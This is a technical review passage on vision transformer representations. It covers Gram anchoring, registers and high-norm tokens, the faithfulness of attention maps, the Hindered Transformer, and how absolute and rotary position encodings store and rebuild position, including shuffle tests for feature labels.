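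Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier state of the same model as a reference. Let sᵢ be the patch tokens of the model in training and gᵢ those of the earlier model for the same image, all scaled to length 1. The added loss is

L = Σᵢⱼ (sᵢ·sⱼ − gᵢ·gⱼ)²

The products sᵢ·sⱼ are the cosine similarities between all pairs of patches, and together they form a Gram matrix. If two patches had a similarity of 0.2 in the earlier model and now have 0.7, the pair adds 0.25 to the loss each time it appears in the sum. Rotating all the tokens together leaves every similarity unchanged, so the loss doesn't fix the tokens themselves, and the model can keep learning new features as long as the similarities stay the same.

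Siméoni and colleagues switched this loss on only after the first million iterations. They then replaced the reference with the current model's averaged copy every 10,000 iterations, up to three times. Most segmentation and depth results improved clearly within 10,000 iterations of switching the loss on, so the damage was reversible. In another version, they gave the reference model the image at twice the resolution and then shrank its feature map to the normal size, which smoothed the map.

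| Reference model | ImageNet | ADE20k | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Iteration 200,000, normal resolution | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Iteration 200,000, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Iteration 100,000, double resolution | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

A reference from iteration one million worked worse, because its similarities had already degraded. The short run with registers had reached 53.0 percent on ADE20k after 150,000 iterations. Anchoring at normal resolution thus restores segmentation to about its early level, and the rest of the gain comes from the sharper reference. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, uses the same loss with a reference from before its patch tokens began to degrade.

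Comparisons between finished models provide less evidence about anchoring. TokenCut found the object in 66.1 percent of VOC 2007 images with DINOv3 and in 55.6 percent with DINOv2-Giant with registers. But Ma and colleagues measured 64.8 percent for the latter when they searched over more TokenCut settings. The two models also differ in size and training data.

DINOv3 also has a few outlier coordinates, which take very large values in every patch of every image and grow with depth. If all tokens share a large coordinate, the cosine similarity between any two of them is close to 1, whatever their other coordinates contain. The final layer norm shrinks these coordinates, so Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying it before using the output. For earlier layers, they found that other rescaling methods, such as batch normalization, worked better.

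### Norms, smooth maps and the right place

The remedies improve different properties, and success on one of them says little about the others.

| Remedy | High norms | Spatial maps | Agreement between token and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | Removed | Isolated artifacts disappear | Probes of ordinary tokens unchanged; Point-in-Box slightly lower |
| Selective pooling | Removed | High scores move to the object | Point-in-Box 10 to 25 points higher |
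| Sparse attention | None to begin with | Regions become more coherent | Not tested separately from segmentation |
| Gram anchoring | Already removed by registers | Similarity maps become smooth again | Depends on model size and reference |

A smooth map is weak evidence that each token describes its own patch, particularly when the training loss rewards smoothness. Segmentation scores are also weak evidence, because a probe could label a building correctly even if all the tokens on it were identical and no longer distinguished a window from a wall.

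In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured agreement with place more directly, in two ways. For appearance, they trained a linear regression to predict a patch's colours, edges and texture from its token. For correspondence, they cut out a tenth of an image, enlarged it to full size and, for each patch of the cutout, found the most similar patch in the original image. A match counted as correct if it lay inside the area they had cut out, so random matches would be right about 10 percent of the time.

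They first used these tests on iBOT, the loss that DINOv2 and DINOv3 apply to hidden patches. They trained ViTs of four sizes on ImageNet with DINO's class-token loss, with and without iBOT. In the Small and Base models, iBOT made patch tokens less local, reducing correct matches by 11.8 and 16.9 percentage points, while appearance remained about as easy to predict. In the Large and Huge models, matches improved by 3.3 and 4.0 points, but appearance became harder to predict from the last layer. The target for a hidden patch is another network's output, not the patch's pixels, so a model can do well on iBOT without keeping fine visual detail.

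Weng and colleagues then added Gram anchoring for the last 40 of 300 epochs. In the Base model with iBOT, correct matches rose from 24.8 to 30.1 percent when the reference was an earlier state of the same model, and to 40.8 percent when the initial reference was a model trained without iBOT. DINO alone reached roughly 41.7 percent. The score for tracking objects through videos rose from 55.5 to 57.6 with the first reference and to 61.4 with the second.

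In the Large model, the reference without iBOT made appearance easier to predict but reduced correct matches. Anchoring seems to pass on the reference's pattern of similarities, including its weaknesses. It also compares patches only within one view of an image, so the loss does not require a patch's token to stay similar when the patch's surroundings or scale change. These models were much smaller than DINOv3 and trained for far less time, so the results may not apply to the severe degradation that Gram anchoring was designed to repair.

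## Whether attention maps show what the model used

Removing outliers from the patches makes attention maps look cleaner, but a clean map explains a model's output only if the model built that output from the patches the map highlights. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this the patch integration assumption, which holds that the class token's output is an average of patch features weighted by the attention map.

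In 2021, DINO's attention maps made it natural to assume that the model's output came from the patches they highlighted. Caron and colleagues took the class token's attention in the last layer, kept the patches that held 60 percent of the weight, and compared them with the outlines of objects in VOC 2012 photographs. The overlap was 45.9 percent for a ViT-Small trained with DINO, 27.3 percent for the same architecture trained with labels, and 22.0 percent for a random baseline. They used the best attention head of each model, so a typical head would score lower.

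### What goes into the output

In the last layer, attention and the skip connection together produce this class token, which then goes through the MLP:

Σ_patches aᵢvᵢ + Σ_registers aⱼvⱼ + a_CLS v_CLS + h_CLS

The a's are attention weights, the v's are value vectors, and h_CLS is the class token from the previous layer, which the skip connection adds unchanged. This formula combines Lappe and Giese's separate formulas for the registers and the skip connection.

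An attention map shows only the weights aᵢ in the first sum. It leaves out the lengths of the value vectors, so a patch with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 10 looks dimmer than a patch with weight 0.3 and a value vector of length 1, even though it adds more. The map also leaves out the size of the other terms. If the colours are scaled to the brightest patch, as is common, the map looks the same whether the patches together receive 90 percent or 10 percent of the attention.

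### Four sizes of DINOv2

Lappe and Giese measured how the class token in DINOv2 divides its last-layer attention between patches and registers. They tested the four published models with registers, which have between 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters, on photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. In Small and Base, the class token attended mostly to patches, while in Large and Giant it put more weight on registers. In Giant, it attended mainly to patches in some images and almost ignored them in others.

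Other measurements fit this trend. Parodi and colleagues found that registers received 17.9 percent of the class token's last-layer attention in Small and 25.6 percent in Base. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that most of the attention in Giant goes to a single register.

A register with a large weight could still contribute little if its value vector is short, or it could duplicate what the patches supply. Lappe and Giese therefore recomputed the attention output in two ways, once with the weights on all registers set to zero and once with the weights on all patches set to zero. They left the skip connection out of this comparison. To compare each partial output with the full one, they used linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which works as follows:

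1. For n images, put the full outputs in the rows of a matrix X and the partial outputs in the rows of a matrix Y. Subtract each column's mean.
2. Compute XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each is an n by n table of dot products that records how similar every pair of images is.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two tables, treating each as one long vector:

CKA = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) · tr(YYᵀYYᵀ))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. CKA is high if the full and partial outputs both place two dogs close together and a truck far away. It equals 1 when the two arrangements of images differ only by a rotation or a change of scale.

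In the Small and Base models, the output from patches alone matched the full output almost perfectly. This match weakened as the models got larger, and in Giant the output from registers alone matched the full output better than the output from patches alone did. The pattern was the same on ImageNet photographs.

Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full output, using one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested it on the partial outputs of one new image per class. With patches alone, its top-five accuracy was poor in Large and Giant. They conclude that the class information in these models doesn't come from the patch features. The test doesn't fully support this, because a classifier trained only on full outputs would also fail if the patch part encoded the class along different directions. Training a second classifier on the patch part would show whether the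 information is there.

For one photograph, they computed the cosine similarity between the patch part and the full attention output of Giant. It was −0.0092, so the two vectors were almost exactly at right angles, although the map over the patches looked clean. They note that not every image gives such an extreme result. If the patch part p and the register part r are themselves at right angles, the cosine similarity between p and p + r is

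‖p‖ / √(‖p‖² + ‖r‖²)

This is 0.71 when the register and patch parts are equally long, and it falls to 0.01 only when the register part is about 100 times as long. In this photograph, the register part must therefore have either been much longer than the patch part or cancelled it.

### Maps that match objects

An attention map can follow an object closely even when the patch part contributes little. In 4,276 ImageNet photographs, Ma and colleagues marked every patch that received more than the map's average attention from the class token in the last layer, then compared the marked patches with the object's true outline. The table gives the average overlap in percent, including results for the methods they used to restrict how much information patches get from the class token.

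| Model | Unmodified | Trained registers | Test-time register | Masking | Value surgery | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 55.2 | 52.0 | 64.6 | 59.3 | 61.3 | 64.8 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 47.4 | 61.4 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 68.3 | – |

Trained registers improve the map's overlap with objects by 14 points in Giant, the model in which Lappe and Giese found the weakest link between patches and output. Someone who chose a model by how well its maps outline objects could therefore pick one whose maps are a poor guide to its output. In Large, trained registers slightly reduce the overlap, so they don't reliably improve the maps by this measure either.

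### Why size might matter

Lappe and Giese suggest that large models have more capacity than the training task requires. Such a model could finish its summary of the image before the last layer and store it in a few tokens, leaving the last layer little to collect from the patches.

However, the four models differ in depth and training as well as capacity. Small and Base have 12 layers, Large has 24 and Giant has 40, so the last layer is a much smaller share of the computation in Giant. The smaller models were also trained to imitate Giant, which may have changed how they build their summaries. Comparing models of equal depth, each trained from scratch, would help separate these causes.

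It's also unclear whether the size limit holds outside DINOv2. Bach and colleagues found high-norm tokens in a small DeiT-III, so a small model from another family may need its own test.

### The skip connection

Lappe and Giese repeated the analysis on the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers, and the link was still missing in Giant. The skip connection has no attention weight, so they compared the length of the vector it adds with the length of the vector contributed by the patches. Both were substantial in the three smaller models, but in Giant the skip connection's vector was much longer.

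They also compared the class token after each layer with its final state. In the three smaller models, the similarity stayed low until the last layer and then jumped, as expected if the last layer collects the summary from the patches. In Giant, the similarity rose gradually, and the class token was very close to its final state one layer before the end. The last attention map in Giant therefore shows only a small correction to a nearly finished summary.

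Comparing lengths can mislead, because a vector that is the same for every image doesn't help distinguish images, however long it is. CKA avoids this problem by subtracting the mean, and its results led to the same conclusion. In the larger models, the patch part alone did not reproduce how the full output arranges images. The class token can thus act as a register, carrying a summary from layer to layer.

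### Do outliers depend on the image?

If high-norm tokens were the same for every image, they could hardly supply the global information that Lappe and Giese attribute to registers. Wang and colleagues came close to claiming that they are the same when they inferred from the tokens' nearly constant direction that they "primarily contain no input information". Darcet and colleagues' earlier probes had suggested that the tokens do contain information about the image.

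Lappe and Giese found the same near-constant direction in registers. In the second-to-last layer of Giant, the register with the highest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. But a few coordinates of this vector were far larger than the rest and almost entirely determined the similarity.

A small example shows how they can hide everything else. Suppose a register has three coordinates, and its values for two images are

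(300, 10, 0) and (300, 0, 10)

The vectors for the two images, (300, 10, 0) and (300, 0, 10), have the same first coordinate but differ in the other two. Their cosine similarity is 90,000/90,100, or 0.9989. Multiplying the first coordinate by 0.01 gives (3, 10, 0) and (3, 0, 10), and the similarity drops to 9/109, or 0.08. The angle between the vectors grows from under 3 degrees to about 85 degrees, although the coordinates that depend on the image haven't changed.

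Layer norm can reduce the influence of the register's huge coordinates before attention uses the token. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks all coordinates by the same factor, but the learned scale that follows differs for each coordinate and can shrink the huge ones much more. Lappe and Giese plotted the register's 100 largest coordinates before and after layer norm and found that the extreme ones had become much smaller. The maps that produce keys and values can also give these coordinates little weight. A linear probe can do the same, which explains why probes and cosine similarity led to opposite conclusions.

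The evidence that these tokens contain information about the image comes from the probes. Lappe and Giese's plot of average values shows only that cosine similarity is a poor test of this. Wang and colleagues may still be right about where the dominant direction comes from, because the model's weights could fix the few huge coordinates while the smaller ones vary with the image.

### Fixed registers and changing outputs

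A model can contain information it doesn't need. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues replaced every register in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.3 to 86.2 percent in DINOv2-Large and stayed at 87.0 percent in DINOv2-Giant. Parodi and colleagues found the same for DINOv2-Base, where accuracy stayed at 74.5 percent when registers were replaced with their averages but fell to 55.2 percent when they were set to zero.

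This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that registers dominate the attention output in Giant. The skip connection, which Lappe and Giese left out when they compared registers with patches, might explain the discrepancy. If the class token already contains nearly all the class information before the last layer, registers can dominate that layer's attention output without having much effect on the final classification.

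Another possibility is that even a fixed register can contribute different amounts for different images. Suppose its value vector is always v, and the class token gives it a weight of 0.9 for one image and 0.3 for another. The contributions are 0.9v and 0.3v, and subtracting their mean leaves 0.3v and −0.3v. If v is long, this difference can strongly affect CKA, although the register contains no information about either image. The wide variation in register attention that Lappe and Giese found in Giant makes this plausible. Repeating their CKA test with average registers would show how much of the mismatch comes from the registers' content and how much from the changing weights.

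### What a last-layer test leaves open

Registers get their information about an image from its patches in earlier layers, either directly or through the class token. Lappe and Giese's results show that Large and Giant take little of their output from the final patch tokens, but these models may still use the parts of the image that the map highlights. An object's pixels could determine the whole output through the registers, and the last attention map would not show that route.

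Parodi and colleagues followed attention through all 12 layers of DINOv2-Small with registers. By layer 6, the class token already gave registers about 20 percent of its attention, so part of the exchange between them happens well before the layer that most maps show. They caution that changing registers in every layer, as they did, may miss dependencies that a test of late layers alone would reveal. Lappe and Giese's test may instead miss dependencies that only changing every layer would reveal.

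Even in Small and Base, where the patch integration assumption holds well, an attention map shows only which tokens store information. To use the map as evidence about the image, one also has to show that each token describes its own patch, or test the pixels directly, as Shi and colleagues did by masking patches.

### Building models without registers

Lappe and Giese recommend that future models have no registers and no class token in the hidden layers. The class token would then collect information only at the end. Ghiasi and colleagues tried this on a 12-layer ViT without retraining it, and accuracy fell by less than six points, so the idea seems feasible at that size. Lappe and Giese did not train such a model, and they say that only a comparison between models of similar complexity can show whether performance would suffer.

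One objection is that registers improve object discovery and, in some models, segmentation. Parodi and colleagues also argue that registers keep patch tokens from depending on the class token. In DINOv2-Small, setting the class token to zero lowered segmentation overlap by 37.1 points without registers but only 0.7 points with them. However, zeroing can exaggerate the effect, and they don't report segmentation with the class token replaced by an average one, which would be a fairer test.

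Registers may not be the only way to get good patch tokens. Lappe and Giese point to SINDER, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2-Giant on 30,000 images so that each outlier became more like its neighbours. With a linear probe, segmentation overlap on ADE20k rose from 48.8 to 51.1 percent, compared with 49.0 percent for the version trained with registers. ImageNet accuracy was 86.3 percent, slightly below the original model (86.5) and the version with registers (87.1). The repaired model still has a class token with a skip connection in every layer, so its attention maps may be no more faithful than before.

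Marouani and colleagues take a less drastic approach and give class and patch tokens separate layers, but the skip connection still carries the class token's summary forward.

### A model with exact patch contributions

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, designed a classifier whose output is an exact sum of contributions from patches. Their Hindered Transformer (HiT) changes the standard layer in two ways:

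1. Patch tokens pass through the MLPs but never attend to one another or to the class token. In the basic version, each token therefore depends only on its own patch.
2. The class token collects information from the patches through attention but skips the MLPs. It also doesn't attend to itself.

Every layer therefore only adds to the class token. If cₗᵢ is what patch i adds in layer l, bₗ is a constant and x₀ is the starting value, the final class token is

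x₀ + Σₗ (bₗ + Σᵢ cₗᵢ)

A linear classifier with weights w for one class gives patch i the score Σₗ w·cₗᵢ. Jeanneret and colleagues divide the constants equally among the patches, so the scores in the map add up to the class score. Unlike a last-layer attention map, the sum includes every layer and accounts for the value vectors.

Preventing patches from exchanging information reduces accuracy. To recover some of the lost accuracy, the model averages blocks of 2 by 2 tokens between some layers. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent. DeiT is an earlier version of the DeiT-III training recipe.

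| Model | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 79.8 | 81.1 |
| DeiT-III | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| HiT with averaging | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| HiT without averaging | 67.8 | 71.5 |

With averaging, HiT scores 6 to 10 points below the standard models. Part of the gap may come from incomplete training, since doubling the training time to 600 epochs raised the Small version from 69.3 to 71.4 percent. Averaging also makes the map less precise, because the model can then attribute a contribution only to a block of patches, and the map splits it equally among them.

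Jeanneret and colleagues tested the maps by starting from a blank image and restoring its regions in the order of their scores. They averaged the probability of the predicted class over the whole process, so a higher result means that the map ranked the important regions earlier. On ImageNet, HiT's own maps scored 0.57. For the same model, attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of all layers, scored 0.40, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, scored 0.49. Even in a model with so little mixing between patches, attention was a worse guide to the important regions than the exact contributions.

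The contributions add up exactly, but they are not independent. Softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so removing one patch changes the weights of all the others. The class token's query also depends on what it collected in earlier layers. A patch's score therefore doesn't measure exactly how much the output would change without that patch. Jeanneret and colleagues also expect the weak interaction between patches to cause problems in spatial tasks. To decide whether a truck is left of a tree, for example, HiT would have to combine the two objects' positions in the class token, because their patch tokens can't exchange information directly.

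## How position is stored and rebuilt inside the network

To tell whether a truck is left of a tree, a network needs to represent where each patch lies. Attention alone doesn't provide this, because in a ViT without a position encoding, rearranging the input patches would rearrange the final patch tokens in the same way and leave the class token unchanged. All information about layout must therefore come from the encoding or from clues in the picture, such as sky, which is usually at the top.

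Two patch tokens can be similar because their patches show the same thing or because the patches lie in the same part of the grid, which makes the similarity hard to interpret.

### Absolute and rotary encodings

Before the first layer, an absolute encoding turns the starting vector x of the patch in row r and column c into

h = x + p(r, c)

where p(r, c) is the learned vector for that slot. From then on, position is part of the token, and later layers can copy it, move it or discard it.

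A rotary encoding adds nothing to the tokens. In every attention layer, it splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair like a point in a plane. Let R(θ) be a rotation by the angle θ, and let ω be the angle per row for one pair. If the query's patch is in row r and the key's patch is in row s, the pair contributes this to the attention score:

(R(ωr)q) · (R(ωs)k) = q · R(ω(s − r))k

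Position affects the dot product of a query in row r and a key in row s only through the offset s − r. With ω = 10 degrees, a query in row 3 and a key in row 5 differ by a rotation of 20 degrees, and so do a query in row 8 and a key in row 10. Each head of a ViT-B has 32 rotated coordinate pairs, 16 for rows and 16 for columns. The values are not rotated, so position can affect a token only by changing how much it attends to other tokens.

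### Separating position from content

Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, introduced a measure of how closely the tokens' similarities follow the grid, the spatial similarity distance correlation (SSDC). For every pair of patches i and j, it uses the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ of their tokens and their distance Dᵢⱼ in steps along rows and columns:

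SSDC = rank correlation between Sᵢⱼ and −Dᵢⱼ

A rank correlation compares only the order of the values. If pairs at distances of 1, 2 and 5 steps have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, closer pairs are always more similar, so SSDC is 1. SSDC is near 0 when similarity is unrelated to distance.

Neighbouring patches often look alike, so a model can have a high SSDC without encoding position. Untrained ViTs without any position encoding scored 0.57 to 0.64. Mannes therefore shuffled the patches' contents among the slots and left each slot's position signal in place, which is like cutting the photograph into its 196 squares and rearranging them. Neighbouring slots then no longer hold neighbouring content, so any remaining structure must come from position.

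Under this shuffle control, SSDC fell to almost zero in models trained without an encoding but stayed well above zero in models with absolute or rotary encodings. It also fell to almost zero in models that had position vectors but received the patches in a new random order at every training step. Position vectors are evidently not enough on their own, and each slot must also correspond to a fixed place in the image during training.

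### Row and column features in absolute models

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) used the shuffle control to find where trained models store position. It compared four ViTs with absolute encodings and four with rotary ones, all 12-layer models of Base or Small size. In the absolute models, the grid structure was present before the first layer. In the rotary models, SSDC started near zero and reached 68 to 100 percent of its peak by layer 4, counting from 0.

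For each absolute model, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 features on the tokens entering layer 2. They searched for features tied to rows or columns by dividing a feature's average activation in its strongest row by its average over the whole grid. A feature active in only one of the 14 rows scores 14, and one equally active in two rows scores 7. For each grid position, they kept the best row feature and the best column feature. Many positions shared a feature, so this left only 20 features in a label-supervised ViT-B and 18 to 24 in the other models.

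In the supervised model, nine of the ten row features each covered a band of one or two adjacent rows, and together these bands tiled the grid in order. Nine of the ten column features did the same for columns. The bands looked the same on photographs of cockatoos, a golf cart and a volcano, and they stayed in place when the researchers shuffled the patches.

A linear probe on shuffled images identified a token's exact slot 99.99 percent of the time in the unmodified model, and 99.7 percent after the SAE reconstructed the tokens. Setting the 20 features to zero reduced this to 22.9 percent, while zeroing 20 random features left it at 99.1 percent. Zeroing only the row features made rows much harder to predict but hardly affected columns, and zeroing only the column features did the opposite. The lost position information did not return in any later layer.

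To test whether classification depends on these features, the researchers swapped the features' activations between tokens. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent. For every row, they added back the part of each token that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so only the chosen features changed.

| Edit at layer 2 | Supervised | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Swap with the same patch of another image | 80.8 | 77.9 | 80.7 |
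| Swap with other patches of the same image | 56.0 | 53.7 | 49.3 |
| Set to zero | 61.5 | 56.6 | 65.2 |
| Zero other, similarly active features | 76.6 | 75.3 | 79.1 |

(AugReg is a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels with strong data augmentation, and SAM is one trained with an optimiser of that name.)

Replacing the features with those from another image barely lowers accuracy as long as they indicate the same position. Moving them to the wrong patches lowers it by 24 to 31 points more. The features were selected only by where on the grid they are active, which did not guarantee that they would affect accuracy. These results are strong evidence that the classifiers use the position these features encode.

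The features contain only part of a model's position information. When the researchers zeroed them but added back the SAE's reconstruction error, the probe's accuracy at layer 2 recovered to between 57 and 93 percent, depending on the model. Much of the position information was in the part of the token that the SAE did not capture. SSDC stayed low, at 0.07 to 0.25, so the features carry most of the grid-like arrangement but not everything that identifies a slot.

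When the position vectors are randomly reassigned among the slots, a probe can still identify every slot, because each one still has its own fixed vector. But SSDC drops to about 0.01, because neighbouring slots no longer have similar vectors. The supervised model's accuracy falls to 28.5 percent.

How much position information survives to the last layer depends on training. On shuffled images, the probe applied to tokens entering layer 11 identified the exact slot for 8 percent of them in the supervised model, 69 percent in DINO and 91 percent in SAM. Position is therefore much more likely to confound late features in DINO and SAM than in the supervised model.

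### Rotations and the image border

The same search found no comparable features in rotary models. The most selective features there scored at most 3.4, while the selected features in absolute models averaged 5.2 to 9.8. This negative result is weaker evidence than the positive one because the SAE works less well on rotary models. Encoding and reconstructing one rotary model's tokens raised SSDC by up to 0.21 before any edit, compared with about 0.06 in two absolute models.

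Rotations can be edited without an SAE. Mannes and colleagues replaced chosen rotations with the identity, which leaves queries and keys unrotated. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of layer 4 probes for row and column. Chance is 7.1 percent. The first model is a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels.

| Rotations removed | Supervised: row | Supervised: column | DINOv3-Base: row | DINOv3-Base: column |
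|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 62.6 | 75.4 | 77.2 |
| Row | 7.8 | 63.4 | 8.2 | 70.3 |
| Column | 71.7 | 7.8 | 81.7 | 8.3 |

So rows and columns are also nearly separate in rotary models, but in the attention computation rather than in the token's features.

Rotations encode only offsets between patches, but the image border offers one way to recover absolute position. A head that mostly attends to the patch above has none to attend to in the top row, so its output there can differ from its output elsewhere. The next layer could then pass this information one row further down. Consistent with this, the probes at layer 4 were right for 95 to 100 percent of patches at the border but only 14 to 56 percent at the centre.

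Patches can also get absolute position from class and register tokens. The keys of these tokens are not rotated, so a patch in row r has the score (R(ωr)q) · k with such a token, which depends on r itself rather than on an offset. When the researchers stopped patches from attending to these tokens, DINOv3's SSDC fell from 0.95 to 0.19 at layer 4 and from 0.85 to 0.54 at layer 11. They attribute most of the early structure to DINOv3's four registers, although the test also blocked its class token. With these tokens blocked, accuracy at the border remained at 72 to 91 percent across the four rotary models, so the border still provided absolute position.

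### Recovering position in later layers

Every layer of a rotary model applies the rotations again, so positional information can return after an early loss. Mannes and colleagues removed all rotations in layers 0 to 5 but kept the later ones. By layer 11, the four models had regained 50 to 71 percent of the lost SSDC. Probes showed weaker recovery. When only the row or only the column rotations were missing from the early layers, the probe for that direction regained 21 to 47 percent of its accuracy above chance.

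What the researchers call rebuilding may be the later layers doing their usual computation on tokens that arrive with less position information, rather than a special repair process. In the supervised ViT-B, rotations in the last six layers alone gave 71 percent of the normal SSDC, compared with 48 percent for rotations in the first six alone. In DINOv3, the early layers mattered more, giving 85 percent compared with 50 percent for the later layers.

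Some heads contribute much more to the recovery than others, and most of these mainly restore either rows or columns. In the supervised ViT-B, removing the rotations of the most important head for recovery from layer 6 onwards lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points when the early rotations were also missing. In the otherwise unmodified model, accuracy fell by 0.5 points, about the same drop as for several other heads, so there is little sign that ordinary classification depends on this head in particular.

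A network can fail to use position information that a probe can read. Researchers removed the rotations from another model, which had been trained with both absolute and rotary encodings. A probe at layer 4 then identified the exact position slightly more often, rising from 85.1 to 88.6 percent, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.5 to 37.4 percent. The absolute encoding still supplied position, but it could not replace the rotations that attention had been trained to use.

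Only two of the models compared, one with absolute position encoding and one with rotary, share a training recipe. They reach the same accuracy but differ in where the grid structure first appears, so the encoding probably causes that difference. All these results come from small and medium-sized models at one resolution. SSDC became less sensitive at a higher resolution, so it may not be a good measure for larger images.

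### Identical pixels with different tokens

If position is part of a token, the same patch should get a different token when it appears elsewhere in the image. Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, tested this on 13 models with two overlapping crops of a photograph, which placed the same pixels at different grid positions. They compared the two tokens for each shared patch, then repeated the comparison after giving shared patches the same position signal in both crops. The table shows the cosine similarities for the largest of three shifts.

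| Model | Encoding | Different positions | Aligned positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Rotary | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| CLIP | Absolute | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Supervised ViT | Absolute | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| DINO | Absolute | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 | Absolute | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| SigLIP2 | Absolute | 0.69 | 0.62 |

In DINOv3, CLIP and the supervised ViT, most of the difference disappears once the positions match. The study attributes any loss of similarity to the position signal because the shared pixels are identical, but the crops differ outside the overlap, and attention can carry that surrounding content into the shared patches' tokens. This mixing probably explains why aligning the positions helps so little in DINOv2. In SigLIP2, alignment reduced similarity at two of the three shifts.

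The same study shows how position can be mistaken for visual matching. The researchers used DINOv2 tokens to match points between the left and right images of stereo pairs, with an average error of 12.6 pixels. When they shuffled the position vectors among the slots, the error fell to 9.9 pixels if both images had the same shuffle, but rose to 65.3 if the shuffles differed.

Shi, Birsak and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the two views need consistent position signals. It also reveals a weakness of the test. Most points moved by less than one patch width between the images, so the correct match was usually in the same slot or next to it. Two tokens could therefore match because they shared a position vector, whatever the patches showed.

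### Clusters that follow location

Clustering has the same problem. Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025), in *Franca*, sorted DINOv2's patch tokens from everyday photographs into about 65,000 clusters and measured how widely each cluster was spread over the grid. If a share pᵢ of a cluster's patches lies in slot i, the spatial entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The positional entropy of a cluster is 0 if all its patches lie in one slot and 7.6 bits if they are spread evenly over 196 slots. Many DINOv2 clusters had low entropy, meaning their patches were concentrated at fixed places in the image.

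The researchers conclude that location drives these clusters more than meaning does. Low entropy alone can't establish this, because some content tends to appear in the same part of an image. A perfect cluster for sky, for example, would also be concentrated near the top.

Their remedy, called RASA, removes position from the tokens of a finished model:

1. Train a linear predictor of each patch's row and column from its token z.
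2. Turn the predictor's two weight vectors into perpendicular directions u and v of length 1.
3. Replace each token by z − (z·u)u − (z·v)v, which removes its components along both directions.
4. Train a new predictor on the result and repeat, eight times in the final version.

RASA increased the clusters' spatial entropy but had little effect on performance. In the Base version of Venkataramanan and colleagues' own model, segmentation by looking up the most similar labelled patches improved from 76.2 to 76.7 percent overlap on VOC. Segmentation with a trained linear probe stayed at 89.4 percent, possibly because a trained probe can learn to ignore position without RASA.

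RASA may also leave some position information behind. A direction that separates the border from the centre has similar values at the top and bottom, so it barely helps predict the row number, and RASA can fail to remove it. The method could also remove image content, since a direction for sky helps predict the row.

### A shuffle test for feature labels

Researchers often name an SAE feature after what its most strongly activating patches show, so they can mistake a feature that tracks position for one that tracks content. If a feature is active in the top two rows of every image, many of those patches in outdoor photographs will show sky, and "sky" will look like a good label. A map of the feature on any one of these photographs would seem to confirm the label.

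Shuffling the patches can separate the two explanations. Suppose sky fills exactly the top two rows of a beach photograph, or 28 of the 196 patches, and a feature is active on all 28. After a random shuffle, those rows contain on average 28 × 28/196 = 4 patches of sky. The table shows what to expect from three kinds of feature.

| What the feature encodes | Active tokens after shuffling | Of these, in the top two rows | Of these, showing sky |
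|---|---|---|---|
| The top two rows | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| Sky | 28 | 4 | 28 |
| Sky in the top two rows | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three features have the same map on the original photograph. After shuffling, the position feature stays active in the same slots, the sky feature moves with the sky patches, and the combined feature is active only where sky patches land in those slots. The same count can be used for clusters by checking whether a patch's cluster depends on its new slot or on its content.

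A real feature will rarely give such clean numbers, so the counts should be averaged over many images and shuffles. Shuffled photographs are also unlike anything in training. In a late layer, a sky feature might be active only when neighbouring patches also show sky, so scattering them could make it inactive even if it doesn't encode position. Shifting the crop by a few patches disrupts the image less, although it still changes what surrounds the region the two crops share.

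Researchers can use how often a feature is active to decide which features to test first. In the four absolute models, the position features were active on 14 to 31 percent of tokens, while the median feature in the dictionary was active on less than 0.5 percent. Features for some common textures may be active just as often, so frequency alone can't identify a position feature without the test.

### Position inferred from the picture

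The shuffle test detects position that comes from a slot, but a network can also infer position from the content of an image. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Active Spatial Guidance*, trained ViTs to do this without any position encoding. Two small networks had to predict each patch's row and column from its final token, and their errors were added to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_task + λ · ½(L_row + L_column)

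λ sets the weight of the extra loss. The two small networks are discarded after training. The table compares four ViT-B models trained from scratch for each task.

| Training | ImageNet-100 accuracy | ADE20K overlap | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encoding | 63.6 | 17.4 | 28.2 |
| Absolute encoding | 66.0 | 17.9 | 28.1 |
| Rotary encoding | 68.1 | 18.0 | 27.3 |
| No encoding, coordinate loss | 72.3 | 19.9 | 25.4 |

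The coordinate loss gives the best result on all three tasks. None of the models trained with it used a positional encoding, so the comparison doesn't show whether the loss would help a rotary model as much. Liu and colleagues note that they have not tested the method with large-scale pretraining.

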